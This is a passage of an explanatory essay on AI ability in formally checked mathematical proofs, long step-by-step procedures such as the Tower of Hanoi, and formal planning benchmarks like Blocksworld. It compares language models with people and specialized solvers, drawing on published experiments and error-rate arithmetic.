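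*Asking the Right Question* (2026) argues that a wrong statement with a valid proof is worse than no proof, but that checking a short statement is far easier than checking hundreds of pages of argument. Checking the statement of the Riemann hypothesis was easier still because Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, had described a formal statement written for Mathlib well before there was a proof. Alpöge used Mathlib's definition, so neither he nor Claude could have made the problem easier by rewording it.

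OpenAI's September 2026 proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, was more controversial. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (OpenAI, 2026) announced a proof, also formalized in Lean, that the motion these equations describe can break down in a finite time. Genewein and colleagues describe it as a solution to the forced version of the problem, in which an outside force acts on the fluid. Superinteressante's *Um brasileiro nos bastidores de uma revolução na matemática*, an interview with Lean's creator Leonardo de Moura, reports that the proof's logic is flawless but that mathematicians were debating whether it answers the original question, a matter Lean can't settle.

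Buzzard's fourth question is about the checker. Lean's kernel has had errors before. A reader of *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026), a post on the theoretical computer science blog Computational Complexity, worried that a swarm of AI agents might find a bug and exploit it. Another reader thought a badly worded statement was the more likely problem. For the Riemann hypothesis, the reviewers ran several checkers written in different programming languages. Mint explains that two of these, con-leche and con-ron, come with formal proofs that they can't accept an incorrect proof. The reviewers also checked an exported copy of the proof that couldn't run any code, in case the original files contained something malicious.

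A checked proof can also be correct without anyone understanding it. ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann* reports that the mathematician Daniel Litt called the Riemann proof "exceedingly likely to be correct" but added that no human understood it yet. Mathematicians had the same complaint about the Navier–Stokes proof. In NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), Javier Gómez-Serrano says the 166-page paper "is not written for humans" and would need serious rewriting before it could teach them much.

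### Whose ability is it?

A model that gets a product right with a calculator isn't superhuman at arithmetic, since a person with the same calculator would get it right too.

The physicist David Deutsch argues in his essay *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (2019) that all thinking is computation, and that any universal computer can perform any computation another can, given enough time and memory. People could therefore think anything an AGI could, except where they lack speed or memory, and technology can make up for both. On this view, being good at sums isn't a lasting advantage of machines, because people can use the same hardware.

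Genewein and colleagues call human performance a "moving target", so they limit the people in their comparison to the technology of 2010. They compare a superintelligence with tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on one problem for ten years. Those experts would have calculators, interpreters and early proof checkers, but no modern language models.

Deutsch's argument is convincing about what people could do in principle, but a model can use the tools much faster. Multiplying two ten-digit numbers on a phone takes 22 key presses, or about 11 seconds at two presses a second. A model that writes 100 tokens a second can write the same request in about 0.3 seconds, though the software needs some time to run it and return the result.

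The gap is larger for longer jobs. Buzzard had planned a five-year project to translate the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean, and de Moura says AI did the work in 11 days. That's about 165 times faster, although this compares a plan with a finished job. OpenAI's system took 17 hours to translate its Navier–Stokes proof into Lean, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours*.

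Some of this speed comes from using many copies at once. OpenAI used roughly 10,000 agents for 88 hours to find the Navier–Stokes proof, or about 100 years of work by a single agent. The reported cost, according to ENTER.CO, was $15 million, enough to pay a hundred mathematicians $150,000 each for a year. The agents were much faster than a hundred mathematicians would have been, but less clearly cheaper.

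The Riemann proof is hard to place on either side of the comparison because Alpöge chose the direction of the research and Claude developed many of the arguments. He wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". Genewein and colleagues avoid this difficulty by choosing the tools of 2010, since a person with a computer today can use Claude.

Even with identical tools, people have to read the results at human speed. If a program returns a thousand numbers and each takes five seconds to read, a person needs 83 minutes to get through them. Genewein and colleagues note that current models can take in several books in seconds. Deutsch could reply that technology might one day speed up human reading and thinking too, but that technology, unlike a calculator, is not yet available.

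## The Tower of Hanoi and long procedures

Language models have to carry out many procedures themselves, such as making the same change throughout a large program or translating a proof line by line. Researchers often test this ability with the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle that has a simple method and can take as many steps as the experimenter wants.

### A simple method with a lot of moves

The puzzle has three pegs, with a stack of disks on the first, the largest at the bottom. The player must move the whole stack to the third peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one.

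To move *n* disks, the player moves the top *n* − 1 to the middle peg, moves the largest disk to the third peg, and then moves the *n* − 1 disks on top of it. The same trick works for the *n* − 1 disks, and so on down to a single disk. If *M*(*n*) is the number of moves, then

*M*(*n*) = 2 × *M*(*n* − 1) + 1

which gives 1, 3, 7, 15 and in general 2ⁿ − 1. Ten disks take 1,023 moves and twenty take 1,048,575, or about 12 days without a break at one move per second.

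There is an even easier method, which doesn't require the player to keep track of stacks within stacks. For an even number of disks it has two rules:

- If the last move wasn't with the smallest disk, move the smallest disk one peg to the right, or from the third peg back to the first.
- If the last move was with the smallest disk, make the only legal move that leaves it where it is.

With two disks, you move the smaller one to the middle peg, the larger one to the third peg, and then the smaller one onto the larger. Someone who knows either method doesn't need to plan. The puzzle then mostly tests whether a person or a machine can follow a known procedure for a long time without making a mistake, so it's closer to repetitive work than to planning.

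### Apple's experiment

In June 2025, researchers at Apple started a long argument when they published *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025). They gave the Tower of Hanoi and three other puzzles to reasoning models, which are language models trained to produce long written working. They tested OpenAI's o3-mini at two settings, DeepSeek-R1 and a smaller model derived from it, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Much stronger models have since replaced all of these.

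The models had to give the complete list of moves without using tools. A simulator checked each move. The solution didn't have to be the shortest, but a single illegal move made the whole answer wrong. The researchers analyzed 25 answers from each model for each number of disks.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet was almost perfect with five disks, which take 31 moves. The reasoning models began to fail at seven or eight disks, and with a few more they almost always failed. DeepSeek-R1, for example, solved the eight-disk puzzle 18.2% of the time, but its accuracy collapsed at nine. Near the point of collapse, the models also wrote out less reasoning than they had for smaller towers, although they were well below their output limits.

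In another test, Shojaee and colleagues included the recursive method in the question, so the models only had to follow it. The researchers expected this to be much easier than finding a method, but the models failed at about the same number of disks. They concluded that reasoning models have trouble with exact computation and with following logical steps, and suggested that current approaches might face fundamental barriers.

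A patient person with a wooden set could probably do better than these models on eight disks. But that person can see where every disk is and which moves are legal. A fairer comparison would be with a person who has to write out all 255 moves using only pencil and paper.

### Which objections hold

The best-known reply came from Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, who argued that the failures came from the design of the experiment. (Lawsen credits Claude with most of the writing.)

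One objection was that the models didn't have room to write out the answers. Lawsen estimates that each move takes about ten tokens. At that rate, the 4,095 moves for 12 disks take about 41,000 tokens, which fits within the 64,000-token limit that applied to Claude and DeepSeek, but 13 disks need about 82,000. The objection therefore holds for the largest towers, and Shojaee and colleagues later removed everything above 12 disks. It doesn't explain the failures at eight disks, where the whole list of moves takes about 2,550 tokens.

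Lawsen accepts that the collapse comes well before the limit, and suggests that the models chose to stop early. In one replication, a model did write that the pattern continued and that it would stop there to keep the answer short. But stopping early would explain only an unfinished list, not the wrong moves that Shojaee and colleagues found. With eight disks, the first mistake typically came around move 40 or 50.

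Lawsen was clearly right about River Crossing, another of the four puzzles, in which actors and their agents have to cross a river by boat. With six or more pairs and a boat that holds three people, the puzzle has no solution, so the experiment had marked models wrong for failing to solve it. Shojaee and colleagues now use only the smaller versions. The mistake was embarrassing, but it doesn't affect the Tower of Hanoi, which always has a solution.

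The most informative objection is that the models had to list every move. Lawsen instead asked several models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for a program that would print the solution for 15 disks, which takes 32,767 moves. They were very accurate, though Lawsen ran only a few trials. A model that can write this program has learned the method, or at least memorized it from the many textbooks that contain it. So its trouble with the list comes from carrying out the method rather than finding it. That would also explain why including the method in the question didn't help.

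Shojaee and colleagues answered that last point with a less familiar puzzle, Checkers Jumping, in which red and blue checkers swap sides by sliding and jumping. Giving the model an algorithm didn't help there either. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the algorithm was to try moves and back up after a dead end, so the model still had to do all the searching.

They also defended the ban on tools. A teacher who sets a calculus exam already has the answers and wants to know whether the students can work them out. That's reasonable. Lawsen's programs likewise don't show that an unaided model can make 32,767 correct moves, because the computer that runs the program makes the moves.

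### How small errors add up

Mistakes compound over a list of moves just as they do over the carries in a long sum. Ten disks take 1,023 moves. If a model gets each move right 99.9% of the time, its errors are independent and it never corrects one, its chance of solving the puzzle is 0.999¹⁰²³, or about 36%.

| Accuracy per move | 5 disks (31 moves) | 7 disks (127) | 8 disks (255) | 10 disks (1,023) |
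|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 73% | 28% | 8% | 0.003% |
| 99.9% | 97% | 88% | 77% | 36% |
| 99.99% | 99.7% | 98.7% | 97.5% | 90% |

Twenty disks are far harder. For an even chance of making all 1,048,575 moves correctly, the error rate would have to be

0.693 ÷ 1,048,575 ≈ 0.00000066

or about 7 errors in 10 million moves. (The 0.693 is the natural logarithm of 2.)

This arithmetic explains much of the collapse. DeepSeek-R1's 18.2% success rate on eight disks corresponds to an error rate of about 0.67% per move. Even if its reasoning stayed the same, that error rate would let it solve seven disks 43% of the time but nine disks only 3% of the time, which would look like a complete breakdown in 25 attempts.

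With an error rate of about 1% per move, the first mistake would also come within the first hundred moves more often than not, however long the list of moves. Shojaee and colleagues found first mistakes this early with ten disks. But they found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet could make more than 100 correct moves with ten disks and then fail before move 50 with twelve. With a constant error rate, the first mistake wouldn't tend to come earlier in a larger puzzle.

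Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, found that a constant rate of independent errors fits the behavior of language models poorly. They propose an explanation based on attention, the part of a transformer that picks out which earlier tokens matter for the next one. In a long list of moves, it has to pick these out from hundreds of tokens that look nearly alike. They propose that attention is always slightly off, that the small errors add up over the length of the task, and that the model writes a wrong token once the total passes a threshold.

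In the simplest version of their model, the typical size of the accumulated error grows in proportion to the length of the task, so good results on short tasks can be a poor guide to results on long ones. Suppose that after 100 steps one standard deviation of this error is a third of the threshold. Accuracy would then be 99.7% on 100-step tasks, 87% on 200-step tasks, 68% on 300-step tasks and 38% on 600-step tasks. A constant error rate that gave 99.7% at 100 steps would still give about 98% at 600.

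Raju and Netrapalli tested their formula on eight repetitive tasks with about 200,000 prompts, using DeepSeek-R1 and two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5. It fit well in many cases, was somewhat off in others, and failed completely in one. They offer the formula as an alternative to the idea that reasoning collapses. I think it better describes what happened at eight disks, but it still describes a real weakness.

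### Errors that lead to more errors

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, studied long procedures with an even simpler task, which requires no planning and no recall of facts from training. The model gets a list of five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. In each turn it receives a word, looks up its number, adds it to a running total and reports the result. If "apple" is worth 31 and "table" is worth −12, the words apple, table, apple should produce 31, 19 and 50.

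The researchers tested seven models of different sizes without letting them write out intermediate steps. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first word, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than an even chance of getting through 15 words without a mistake. The models had almost no trouble looking up numbers or adding pairs of numbers as separate tasks, but they struggled to do both while keeping a running total.

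Accuracy also fell as the task went on. The researchers counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to whatever total it had last reported, so carried-over mistakes alone don't explain the decline. To find the cause, they edited the conversation record so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers were wrong. The more errors the record contained, the more new ones the model made.

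This behaviour makes some sense in a model trained to predict text, because a page of wrong sums is more likely than a page of correct ones to continue with another wrong sum. Larger models did better in long conversations, but their own errors still affected them. People usually get better at a task as they repeat it, so this weakness is rather unlike a human one. It is also the opposite of what one would expect from a machine that doesn't get tired.

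Reasoning models were mostly unaffected by their earlier mistakes. At turn 100, versions of Qwen3 that wrote out their working were equally accurate whether their earlier answers were all wrong or all right. Their working didn't refer back to those answers. Hiding older turns from the other models also helped.

Sinha and colleagues then gave reasoning models many words at once and looked for the longest list that each could add up correctly at least 80% of the time:

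| Model | Steps |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 |
| Grok 4 | 384 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 |

Without written working, even very large models couldn't manage more than six words. If errors are independent, GPT-5's result of 2,176 words implies about one mistake in 10,000 steps, which is similar to its error rate in multiplication. Nobody gave this test to people, but a bookkeeper taking five seconds a word would need about three hours to process that many.

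Models differ widely partly because small differences in accuracy per step compound. Raising that accuracy from 99% to 99.9% adds less than a point to a single-step score, but it raises the number of steps a model has an even chance of completing from 69 to 693. The "illusion" in the title is that progress can look slow on short questions while the length of task a model can finish grows very quickly.

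A model can be good at arithmetic and still lose its place in a procedure, as people do when they read down a long column of figures. *When LLMs Stop Following Steps* (2026) gave 15 models an arithmetic procedure and two numbers to apply it to, in more than 55,000 examples. Many of the failures involved missing answers, skipped steps or inconsistent intermediate values.

### A million moves without an error

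If long records cause mistakes, one remedy is to start afresh for every step. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, did this for the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks. They used GPT-4.1 mini, a small and cheap model that wasn't trained to reason at length. For each move, their system worked like this:

1. Ordinary software gives the model the rules of the puzzle, the easy two-rule method, the last move and the current position. The model sees nothing else.
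2. The model writes the next move and the position that results from it.
3. The software discards any answer that is longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format.
4. The software asks again until one answer is three votes ahead of every other, then uses it as the starting point for the next move.

The system made all 1,048,575 moves correctly.

Voting was essential. GPT-4.1 mini made roughly one mistake in 1,000 moves when its answers were short, so a single attempt at each move would have produced about a thousand mistakes. Suppose the software takes the majority of three answers instead, and the errors are independent. The majority is wrong only if at least two answers are wrong. Treating all wrong answers as identical, which is the worst case, the chance of this is

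3 × 0.001² × 0.999 + 0.001³ ≈ 0.000003

Over a million moves, that still leaves about three errors on average, and only about a 4% chance of a perfect run. With a majority of five, at least three answers have to be wrong, and the chance of that is about

10 × 0.001³ = 0.00000001

Going from three votes to five raises the same model's chance of a perfect run from very low to about 99%.

Waiting for a three-vote lead is more reliable still, with about one error in a billion moves and so a 99.9% chance of completing a million moves without a mistake. For 99.7% of moves, three votes are enough to reach that lead. Each extra vote in the required lead cuts the error rate by another factor of about a thousand, so a four-vote lead would be enough for 30 disks, which take a thousand times as many moves as 20.

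This depends on splitting the task into very small steps. If the software took a vote on complete million-move lists instead, almost none of the lists would be right, so the correct one would get almost no votes.

The mathematician John von Neumann worked out the basic idea in a 1956 paper on building reliable machines from unreliable parts. He proposed running several copies of a component and taking the majority result, but he had to allow for the voting parts failing too. Meyerson and colleagues had a simpler problem, because ordinary software can count votes practically without error.

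They point out that computers themselves depend on error correction, since individual bits in memory and communication get lost or flipped all the time. So engineers added some of the exactness that the usual argument for superhuman machines starts from. A reasoner running on that hardware needs its own error correction to catch wrong moves, because the hardware only corrects bits.

Credit for the result belongs to the combined system. The model had no calculator or solver, but software stored the position, threw out bad answers and counted the votes, and people supplied the method. Solving the puzzle this way took over three million calls to the model, while a program of a dozen lines could print the same moves on a laptop within seconds. The researchers chose the puzzle to test reliability. In a smaller experiment, models split up multiplications and voted on the pieces. They got every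 five-digit by five-digit product right and about 95% of the six-digit ones.

### When the votes are wrong together

Like the emulation's double-checking, voting helps only if different attempts go wrong in different places. If a model gets a particular move wrong 60% of the time, always in the same way, taking a majority vote raises the error rate to 65% with three attempts and 68% with five.

Before the full run, Meyerson and colleagues tested whether GPT-4.1 mini would repeat its mistakes. It attempted 10,000 randomly chosen moves twice and got none of them wrong both times. Discarding suspect answers also helped. Once an answer ran past about 700 tokens, its chance of being wrong rose to roughly 10%, and software can reject such long answers without knowing the right move. In one of them, the model overlooked that disk 1 was on top of disk 2. It then found three legal moves where the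 method should leave only one, and repeated the same reasoning until it ran out of tokens.

One move still came close to failing and took 18 votes. The software lists the disks on each peg from bottom to top, and the third peg held disks 14 down to 2, with a few missing. In the wrong answers, the model took 14, the first number in the list, as the top disk and moved disk 13 onto it. It misread the list the same way in different attempts, so its errors weren't independent. The right answer won because the model gave it more often.

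The approach fails on some puzzles. *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) tried it on Checkers Jumping, this time with a proper step-by-step method in the question. With *n* checkers on each side, the puzzle takes (*n* + 1)² − 1 moves, so even 15 on each side need only 255. The models handled most moves easily, but on a few, OpenAI's o4-mini and GPT-5.2 were wrong more than half the time, and no amount of voting could correct those errors. On the Tower of Hanoi with up to 12 disks, o4-mini's error rate was at most 8% on every move, which is high but well within what voting can correct.

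Misjudging a particular position was a bigger problem than length. Working one step at a time, with voting, GPT-5.2 solved the puzzle with 16 checkers on each side 96% of the time. It never solved the puzzle with 15, because that one included a position it consistently misjudged.

To fix this, Pushkin and Abbé had the model look ahead when the votes on a move disagree. The model writes out the next eight moves, starting both from the current position and from the one before. A bad move often leads to trouble a few moves later, and the model may notice and correct the move. The software then takes a vote among these longer attempts. This way, GPT-5.2 solved the puzzle with 15 checkers on each side every time, and with 17 on each side 80% of the time. It ran at a low-effort setting, so it could probably do better.

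This gives up some of the isolation that made single steps reliable, and it can't catch a wrong move if all the first votes agree on it. But different models had trouble with different moves, so votes from several models might catch some of those errors.

Splitting up a task also requires somebody to know the steps. People have known the steps for the Tower of Hanoi for more than a century. Meyerson and colleagues leave open whether there are important problems that nobody can split into small enough steps, or that would take too much computation to split.

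## Block-stacking and other formal planning problems

The Tower of Hanoi has a known method, but planning in the strict sense requires the machine to find the sequence of actions itself. Researchers usually study this with formal planning problems, which specify every relevant fact and every possible action.

### Three blocks and six actions

A formal planning problem has an initial state, a set of actions and a goal. The initial state is a list of facts, and any fact that isn't on the list counts as false. Each action has preconditions, which are facts that must be true before it can happen, and effects, which are facts it makes true or false. The goal is also a list of facts. A plan is valid if each action's preconditions are true when its turn comes and every fact in the goal is true after the last action.

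The standard example is Blocksworld, in which a robot hand moves blocks around a table one at a time. *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2023) lists three preconditions for picking up a block: nothing is on top of the block, the block is on the table, and the hand is empty. Afterwards the hand is holding the block, and all three preconditions are false.

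*Learning to Search and Searching to Learn for Generalization in Planning* (2026) has an example with three blocks. Block 3 is on block 2, which is on block 1, which is on the table. The goal is to have block 1 on block 2. This plan works:

1. Lift block 3 off block 2.
2. Put block 3 on the table.
3. Lift block 2 off block 1.
4. Put block 2 on the table.
5. Pick up block 1.
6. Stack block 1 on block 2.

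There is no shorter plan, because all three blocks have to move and each move takes two actions.

### How a solver searches

A computer could solve this problem by trying every arrangement. Three blocks can stand on a table in only 13 ways: six single towers, six pairs with a block beside them, and one with no towers. But ten blocks have about 59 million arrangements, and twenty have about 3.3 × 10²⁰. As with the brute-force search described earlier, faster hardware doesn't help much, since five extra blocks more than cancel a million-fold speed-up.

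The same thing happens in other kinds of planning. If a problem involves *n* facts that can each be true or false, it can have up to 2ⁿ states, so every extra fact may double the number.

Solvers, the special-purpose programs for such problems, therefore try to avoid looking at most states. They use a heuristic, a quick estimate of how far a state is from the goal, and explore the most promising states first. One common heuristic assumes that actions never make a fact false. In this relaxed version of the three-block problem, the hand still counts as empty while it is holding a block, so it never has to put one down. Four actions are then enough: lift block 3, lift block 2, pick up block 1 and stack it. The relaxed problem is much easier because facts only accumulate, and its solution is a rough guide to the real one.

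Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026), in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, tested a version that counts the actions needed for each precondition separately and adds them up. In the three-block problem, it counts lifting block 3 twice and gives an estimate of 5 actions, while the true length is 6. Across three kinds of problem, its ranking of problems by difficulty had a correlation of 0.93 with the ranking by true plan length, where 1 is perfect agreement. A neural network the researchers designed for the same job had a correlation of 0.40. The problems were small, though, with plans of at most 12 actions.

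Heuristics can also mislead, and no known method is fast on every planning problem. In some problems, even the shortest plan is exponentially long. The Tower of Hanoi with n disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so a solver that knew the answer at once would still have to write them all out.

These limits apply to planning in general, but a particular kind of problem may be much easier. In Blocksworld, you can always put every block on the table and then build the towers you want from the bottom up, which never takes more than four actions per block. The plan may be longer than necessary, but finding it takes hardly any search.

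Better methods can therefore matter more than faster chips. The production-planning benchmark that Sotala cites improved 43-million-fold between 1988 and 2003, enough to cut an 82-year job to about a minute. Faster hardware alone would have cut it to about a month, and the rest of the improvement came from better algorithms. Sotala also mentions a 30,000-fold improvement from algorithms between 1991 and 2008 in mixed integer programming, which handles problems where some quantities must be whole numbers, such as how many trucks to send.

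So machines became better than people at this kind of planning well before any machine could reason generally, using methods that people had designed for it.

### Language models from 2022 to 2024

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and others at Arizona State University created *PlanBench* (2022), the best-known test of whether language models can plan. It includes several kinds of question about actions and change, but its most widely used part is a set of 600 Blocksworld problems with three to five blocks.

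Mystery Blocksworld is a variant that replaces the names of the actions and facts with uninformative ones. The problems are otherwise identical, and they are just as easy for a solver. A model that has only learned how people write about stacking blocks should do much worse on them than on the originals.

*LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024) gives results for later models, including OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model. The first two rows below come from the 2023 study, in which the models also saw a worked example.

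| Planner | Ordinary names, solved of 600 | Mystery names, solved of 600 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 6 | |
| InstructGPT | 41 | |
| GPT-4 | 210 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 376 | 5 |
| o1-preview | 587 | 317 |
| Fast Downward (solver) | 600 | 600 |

Before o1-preview, the models depended heavily on familiar names. Even when the researchers told GPT-4 how to translate the mystery names back into ordinary ones, it solved only 10% of the problems. The same weakness appeared in other experiments. In *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (2026), GPT-4.1 solved 92% of ordinary block problems but 18% of the renamed ones. As Debnath and colleagues renamed more of the facts, a model's success rate fell from 67.5% to 40%, although the model could write only 2,048 tokens per answer.

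The 2023 study also gave 50 people one ordinary problem each, after showing them an example. They wrote a plan in their own words and then entered it by choosing actions from a list, with a bonus for a valid plan. Of these people, 39 (78%) succeeded, and 35 of those found a shortest plan, though nobody had asked for one. So most people could solve these problems when GPT-3 almost never could, but by 2024 o1-preview did better than the people had.

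o1-preview was still much less reliable than a solver. It solved about 24% of 110 larger problems, which had 6 to 20 blocks and needed plans of at least 20 actions. The researchers also gave it 100 problems that they had made impossible. It recognized 27 of them as impossible, but for 54 it wrote a full plan that couldn't work. On the original 600 problems, it took about 40 seconds per problem and cost $42 per hundred. Fast Downward took about a quarter of a second per problem on a personal computer and cost practically nothing.

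### Models catch up with solvers

The next generation of models could handle far larger problems. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) created 360 new problems of eight kinds, based on the 2023 International Planning Competition, for *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (first titled *The 2025 Planning Performance of Frontier Large Language Models*). The Blocksworld problems had up to 477 blocks.

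Each model had one attempt per problem and no tools, and a separate program checked its plan. The solvers had 30 minutes per problem. LAMA is the solver researchers most often compare with language models, and DecStar and Scorpion Maidu each won a track of the competition.

| Planner | Ordinary names, solved of 360 | Random names, solved of 360 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (solver) | 234 | 234 |
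| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| DecStar (solver) | 227 | 227 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| LAMA (solver) | 204 | 204 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |

The totals combine very different results on different kinds of problem. In one kind, called Spanner, a worker walks along a one-way path to a gate, picking up spanners on the way, and then tightens the nuts at the gate. Each spanner works only once. GPT-5 and both Gemini 3 models solved all 45 of these problems, while LAMA solved 15. LAMA's relaxed heuristic is probably part of the reason. It assumes that nothing ever becomes false, so a used spanner still works and one spanner looks like enough for every nut. In the actual problem, a worker who reaches the gate with too few spanners can't go back for more.

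The solvers did better on other kinds of problems. All three solved all 45 elevator problems, while Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 36. LAMA solved 34 problems about coordinating planetary rovers, and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 16.

Random names still lowered the models' scores, but much less than they had lowered GPT-4's. Gemini 3.1 Pro's written reasoning showed that it often recognized the hidden problem from its structure, such as the warehouse puzzle Sokoban, so it may have remembered similar problems from training. But this can't be the whole explanation, because on the four kinds of problem that it never recognized, it solved almost as many with random names (134) as with ordinary ones (141).

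Some of the models' valid plans had more than 200 actions, and one that GPT-5 wrote for an elevator problem had 1,729. To have an even chance of getting 1,729 actions right in a row, a planner must average no more than about one mistake per 2,500 actions. Nobody gave these problems to people, but few would write a plan that long without a mistake.

The models needed far more computing hardware than the solvers. Each solver used one processor core and typically finished within seconds when it succeeded, while DeepSeek-R1 needs more than 1,000 gigabytes of graphics memory to run.

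### Shortest plans

Corrêa and colleagues accepted any valid plan, however long. Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, asked whether Gemini 3 Pro could find the shortest one. They used block problems with a convenient structure. Each block that has to go into the new tower starts in a tower of its own, so the hand can clear the starting towers one by one. If the bottom block of the new tower doesn't have to move, then

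actions in the shortest plan = 2 × blocks in the way + 2 × (blocks in the new tower − 1)

For example, in one problem with 50 blocks, the goal is to put block 3 on top of block 16. Seven blocks are stacked on block 3 and three on block 16. Moving a block takes two actions, so the shortest plan has 2 × 10 + 2 × 1 = 22 actions.

When the researchers increased the number of blocks in the new tower, LAMA began to have difficulty at about 25. A solver that guarantees shortest plans solved none of the problems within the limit of 60 seconds each. Gemini 3 Pro found shortest plans for some towers of more than 100 blocks. It used about 47 reasoning tokens per action, or about 1,000 for the 22-action plan.

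Bohnet and colleagues write that the model follows the theoretical limit "with near-perfect precision". That seems generous, because in this series the model solved about 58% of the problems and found a shortest plan for only 21%. When they put two of the needed blocks in each starting tower, so that the simple method no longer gave the shortest plan, the share with a shortest plan fell to 10%.

A few lines of code could also solve all the simpler problems, because the method is regular. But the model still had to work out that each tower could be handled separately, and the general solvers got stuck searching through irrelevant combinations.

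Corrêa and colleagues think solvers still have a decisive advantage when a plan must be the shortest possible. A solver built for this can prove that no shorter plan exists, but a model that finds the shortest plan usually can't show that it is the shortest.

In *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave 1,040 questions to smaller open models, with up to 27 billion weights. The larger of these models, and models that wrote out their working, were better at saying which actions were possible and what would happen next. They improved much less at judging whether a state could ever be reached, or which facts every successful plan must make true along the way. Letting the models keep files of visited states and dead ends didn't fix this.

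A model can answer the first kind of question by simulating one step, but the second may require surveying a great many possible paths, which is what solvers are designed to do. However, the tested models are much smaller than Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the result may not apply to the best models.

### Should models plan or only propose?

Kambhampati has long argued that language models shouldn't plan alone. In the setup he favors, LLM-Modulo, a model proposes a plan and a sound checker (one that never accepts an invalid plan) tests it. *Localizing and Correcting Errors for LLM-based Planners* (2026) describes this as treating models as approximate sources of knowledge rather than as reliable planners.

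A formal plan is easy to check even when it is hard to find. A checker goes through the actions in order, tests each one's preconditions and updates the list of facts. If the plan fails, the model can try again.

In 2024, Valmeekam and colleagues reported that such a system solved 82% of a subset of the Blocksworld problems. The best ordinary model at the time, working alone, solved about 63% of the full set. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024) applied the same approach to o1. The system could still fail to find a plan, but it never presented a wrong plan as correct.

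A model and a solver can also divide the work in other ways. In 2023, Valmeekam and colleagues gave InstructGPT's plans for the 600 block problems to LPG, a solver that finds and repairs flaws in a draft plan. All 600 repaired plans were valid. They averaged 11.7 actions and differed from the drafts by an average of 7.2 edits, so the solver probably did more than half of the work. In *SokoBench* (2026), the model only translates a Sokoban puzzle into formal language, and a solver such as Fast Downward finds the plan. This is considerably slower than letting the model reason alone.

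The obvious reply to Kambhampati is that newer models plan well unaided. Corrêa and colleagues think the question of whether they can plan at all is now being settled in the models' favor. They are right about formal problems, and the older claim that language models can't plan is out of date. The advice to check their plans is still useful, because Gemini 3.1 Pro failed on 115 of the 360 problems, and a user without a checker would have had trouble telling its valid plans from the others.

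As with mathematical proofs, the written description can still be wrong. If the description of a warehouse leaves out a locked door, a plan that goes through that door will still pass the check.

In *Provably Complete Generalized Planning with LLMs*, Stein, Jain and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6-Sol write a single program to solve every problem of a given kind, rather than a separate plan for each, along with a proof in Lean that the program always works. For Spanner, the strategy is to pick up every spanner on the way to the gate and then use a different one for each nut.

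Researchers obtained programs with valid proofs for 12 of 13 kinds of planning problem. Each proof covers infinitely many problems, which testing cannot do. People still had to specify which problems counted as valid, and the strategies came from earlier work that had also used language models.

The solvers of 2003 were fast because experts had spent years improving them, but here a general model wrote the specialized program. The program can then produce plans quickly and reliably without the model. A reasoner that can write such programs may not need to be superhuman at planning, at least for problems that somebody has already described formally.

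### People and the traveling salesperson

Three-block problems are too easy to be much of a test of how well people plan. A harder test is the traveling-salesperson problem, in which the task is to find the shortest tour that visits every city on a map once and returns to the start. The number of possible tours grows faster than exponentially with the number of cities. Ten cities have 181,440 possible tours, and 24 have about 1.3 × 10²².

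People are surprisingly good at finding short tours through a set of cities. In *Understanding Human-like Solutions in Combinatorial Optimization via Learning and Search*, Yan, Zhu and colleagues (2026) collected more than 20 million tours from 1,107 people, on 150,000 maps with 10 to 24 cities. The tours were only about 10% longer than the shortest possible. On average, a person's tour shared 58% of its legs with the shortest tour, but only 50% with a tour by another randomly chosen person.

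They thought longer before the first move than before later ones, which suggests that they formed a rough overall route and then followed it, rather than checking 10²² tours.

Specialized programs are still far ahead. One called Concorde has found the shortest tour through 85,900 cities and proved that it was the shortest. It rules out huge groups of tours at once, so the number of possible tours is a poor guide to how hard a particular map is for a good program, although no known method is fast on every map.

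Human skill here is also rather narrow. Yampolskiy quotes the AI researcher François Chollet, who points out that people do much worse when they have to find the longest tour instead of the shortest. They do worse even than a very simple rule, always go to the farthest city not yet visited. The map and the possible tours are the same in both versions, so people must be relying on something that helps only with short tours, probably their sense of what a neat route looks like. This is a bit like GPT-4's trouble when the blocks' names were removed, since people and GPT-4 both planned well only when the problem came in a familiar form.

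### Projects and careers

Much of the work in planning a research project or a career is thinking of possible actions, which aren't listed in advance, and guessing what they would lead to. Applying for a job, for example, doesn't guarantee getting it. The goal can also change, as when a law student discovers after two years that she would rather teach.

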